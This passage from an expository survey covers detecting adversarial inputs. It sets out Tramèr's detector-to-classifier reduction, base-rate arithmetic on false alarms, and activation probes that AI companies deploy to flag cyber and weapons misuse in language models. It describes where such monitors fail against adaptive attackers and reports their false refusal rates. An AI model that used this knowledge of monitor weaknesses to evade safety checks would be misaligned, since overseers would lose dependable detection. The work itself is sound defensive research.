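From any such system one can build a classifier that never rejects. Given an input $\hat x$, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier works as follows:

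1. Run the original system on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the system accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

This classifier is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ wherever the original system was robust at $\epsilon$. Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to reach $\hat x$. The search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is in range and the system accepts it. Any accepted input $x'$ that the search finds satisfies

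$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon,$$

and within $\epsilon$ of $x$ the system never gives a wrong label. So the label of $x'$ must be correct.

For example, consider a picture of a dog and a row of altered versions, numbered by their distance from the original. The system labels versions 0 to 3 "dog", rejects versions 4 to 8, and labels version 9 "cat", so it is robust at a distance of 8. If an attacker submits version 4, the new classifier searches versions 0 to 8 and finds only the label "dog". If the attacker submits version 5, it searches versions 1 to 9 and might return "cat". The guarantee therefore holds only up to a distance of 4, half the original distance.

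Error-correcting codes have the same property. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proves a converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled input within $\epsilon/2$. This lowers clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects clean inputs too close to a class boundary.

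### Checking a claimed detection rate

The construction turns a claim about detection into a claim about classification, where researchers have a much better idea of what is achievable. Most papers report error rates for the detector and classifier separately, so Tramèr combines them:

$$\text{robust accuracy with rejection}\ \ge\ 1-\text{false positives}-\text{missed attacks}-\text{clean errors}.$$

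One CIFAR-10 detector was paired with a classifier that misclassified 5% of clean images. The detector wrongly flagged at most 20% of clean images and missed at most 19% of attacks with an $L_2$ budget of 4. Together, these error rates give a robust accuracy of at least 56%, which implies that a classifier with 56% accuracy at a budget of 2 exists. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. This gap suggests that the adaptive attacks the designers used to test their detector were too weak.

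He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied a classifier much better than the best available at the time. The table shows three that use the density, LID and Mahalanobis scores, and a 2019 CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues.

| Detector | Data | Budget $\epsilon$ | Implied accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ (%) | Best known accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.7 | 43 | 36 |
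| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | $L_2$, 4.2 | 99 | 72 |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 20/255 | 81 | 59 |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.9 | 75 | 30 |

Tramèr treats the 14 papers' results as if they held for every attack within the budget, and the check makes that reading implausible. A defender would like to rely on that reading, but most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, so these figures don't show that the original measurements were wrong.

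The check can't be applied to a paper that reports only an AUROC, because it needs error rates at a particular threshold. It also requires a true distance measure, because the proof relies on the triangle inequality. The usual measure of the size of a sticker placed on an object, for example, violates that inequality.

### What the slow classifier leaves open

The search in step 2 is usually impossible in practice because it would have to explore a region with thousands of dimensions through a deep network, and no known method does this reliably. A detector that beats the best classifiers would therefore imply only that a very slow classifier can be more robust than any fast one, which contradicts no theorem.

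Tramèr doubts this but doesn't rule it out. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence suggests that robustness is limited more by data than by computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but robust accuracy drops on new ones. The slow classifier also uses its extra computation only when it labels an input, which is presumably less useful than unlimited computation during training.

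Results from defences with mathematical guarantees give some support to the factor of two, since a weak attack can't inflate them. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and one such detector had a proven accuracy with rejection of 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. This evidence is suggestive at best, because extra computation clearly can help guaranteed defences.

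The factor of two is also an advantage for detection. Matching a classifier's accuracy at twice the distance would be useful, even if it is far less than many detection papers seem to suggest is possible.

### The 2026 detectors

Two of the three 2026 detectors for altered images described earlier were tested against attackers trying to evade them. For the third, NeuroTrace, Ben Hmida and colleagues list four evaluation protocols, all of which use attacks that were not designed to evade it.

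Tramèr's check shows that those results are little evidence of how well detection works against an informed attacker. NeuroTrace's lowest detection rate for a single attack on CIFAR-10 was 89%, with 1% false positives and a classifier that is wrong about 5% of the time. If this detection rate held for all attacks within the budget of 0.3, it would imply that a classifier could reach 83% accuracy under attacks with a budget of 0.15, or about 38/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.28% at only 8/255, and its accuracy at 38/255 can't be higher.

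Vashagh and Razavi-Far directly attacked their verifier and four simpler detectors based on confidence or hidden activations. The simpler detectors missed between 97% and 100% of the attacks aimed at them. One of them, a Mahalanobis detector that ignores correlations between neurons, had an AUROC of 0.55% on CIFAR-10, meaning that it scored nearly every adversarial image as less suspicious than a typical clean one. Lee and colleagues had reported AUROCs above 90% for the full version, but against attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

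The verifier did much better, but it still missed 51% to 58% of the $L_\infty$ attacks while flagging a little over 5% of clean images. It also missed nearly all the C&W attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

By Tramèr's formula, the verifier's results for PGD on CIFAR-10 give a robust accuracy with rejection of about 30%. This figure is plausible, but it is well below the 75.28% that Bunzel's best classifier achieves at the same budget without rejecting any inputs. The two use different networks, and the formula gives only a lower bound, but the gap is still relevant to a defender choosing between them.

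The check doesn't apply to GraphRectify, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far give its headline result as an AUROC.

### When attacks are rare

Even a detector that no attacker can evade may be wrong in nearly all of its alarms. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of adversarial inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of a million inputs, 100 are adversarial and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

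$$\frac{95}{95+49{,}995}\approx 0.0019,$$

or about 0.2%.

The table shows what happens when the detector improves. Each row assumes the same million inputs.

| Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
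| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are right depends far more on the false-positive rate than on catching every attack. Even a detector that catches every attack needs a false-positive rate about as low as the rate of attacks for half its alarms to be right.

The alarms are still informative, because an adversarial input is 19 times as likely as a clean one to set off the first detector. An alarm therefore raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to 0.19%. That is far too low to justify blocking a customer, but it may be enough for a second, more demanding check.

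### The defenders' case

Adaptive tests assume an attacker who knows a great deal, but many real attackers don't. Someone who downloads a standard attack and runs it against a surrogate model is close to Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker, and detectors often do well against such attackers. A perfect-knowledge test measures a detector's worst-case performance rather than its average performance.

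Detection can also make an attack harder. Suppose an attacker needs to get five altered images in a row past the detector, and each has a 57% chance of evading it, roughly the verifier's miss rate on CIFAR-10. If the chances are independent, all five succeed only 6% of the time. Detection helps most when an alarm has consequences, such as a blocked account. It helps much less if the attacker has a copy of the detector and can check each image in advance.

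Defenders can combine signals too. In the base-rate example, suppose a second detector with the same error rates checks only the inputs the first one flagged. If their errors are independent, about 90 of the 100 attacks remain flagged, along with 2,500 false alarms, and the share of correct alarms rises from 0.2% to 3.5%. In practice the errors may well overlap, especially when both detectors use activations from the same network. An adaptive attacker can also target the whole combination, as Zhang and colleagues did with the layer vote.

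### Probes in deployed language models

Companies that run large language models have adopted a related method. A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes hidden activations for each one. A small probe can read these activations and estimate whether a conversation is harmful, for example because someone is asking for help with a cyberattack. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds little computation.

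Designers train these probes on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, so the probes don't depend on attacks looking abnormal. In this they are like the linear probes that predict an image's class. The base-rate problem still applies, because most conversations are harmless.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's two-stage system for detecting content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The final score combines both. The researchers found that the probe and the classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did, and combining scores helps when errors are independent.

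During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges for further checking, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. The full system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier system that ran one large classifier on every exchange, but its refusal rate was slightly higher than the earlier system's 0.038%.

The 0.05% refusal rate includes any correct refusals, so at most 0.05% of traffic was wrongly refused. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful, the system would refuse 500 exchanges per million, and at most 100 of those refusals (20%) could be correct. If the system refused everything the probe passed on, at most 0.2% of its refusals could be correct.

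Google DeepMind has deployed probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. They chose the threshold by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.71% of harmless questions about computer security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, wrongly flagged 0.3% and 14.09%, and both missed 8.58% of short attack prompts. The probe was competitive with Gemini at a tiny fraction of the cost, but a 0.7% error rate would still mean 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts. The researchers got the best results by consulting a language model only when the probe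 was unsure.

OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that it deploys two of the models, Sol and Terra, with activation classifiers for sensitive subjects. These classifiers can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still generating it.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its own model, Beam. The researchers divided long conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor reduced the system's output by 0.6% with 64 users, and running it on the existing processors reduced output by 4.8%.

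The false-positive rate depended heavily on the kind of conversation. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations in the main test set, which contains many about security, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. A stricter threshold lowered the rate for coding sessions to 0.09%, but it also lowered the share of harmful conversations caught from 94.1% to 80.2%. If 1 session in 10,000 were harmful and the rest resembled the coding sessions, about 1.7% of flagged sessions would be harmful at the first threshold and about 8% at the stricter one.

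Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when attacks flagged by the probe were counted as blocked. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so this is good evidence about uninformed attackers but little evidence about informed ones.

There is less evidence on attackers who adapt. Testers hired to break Anthropic's full system made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. That is 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for an older system without a probe. The lower rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single event, and it measures the whole system, not the probe alone. Kramár and colleagues say their own techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.
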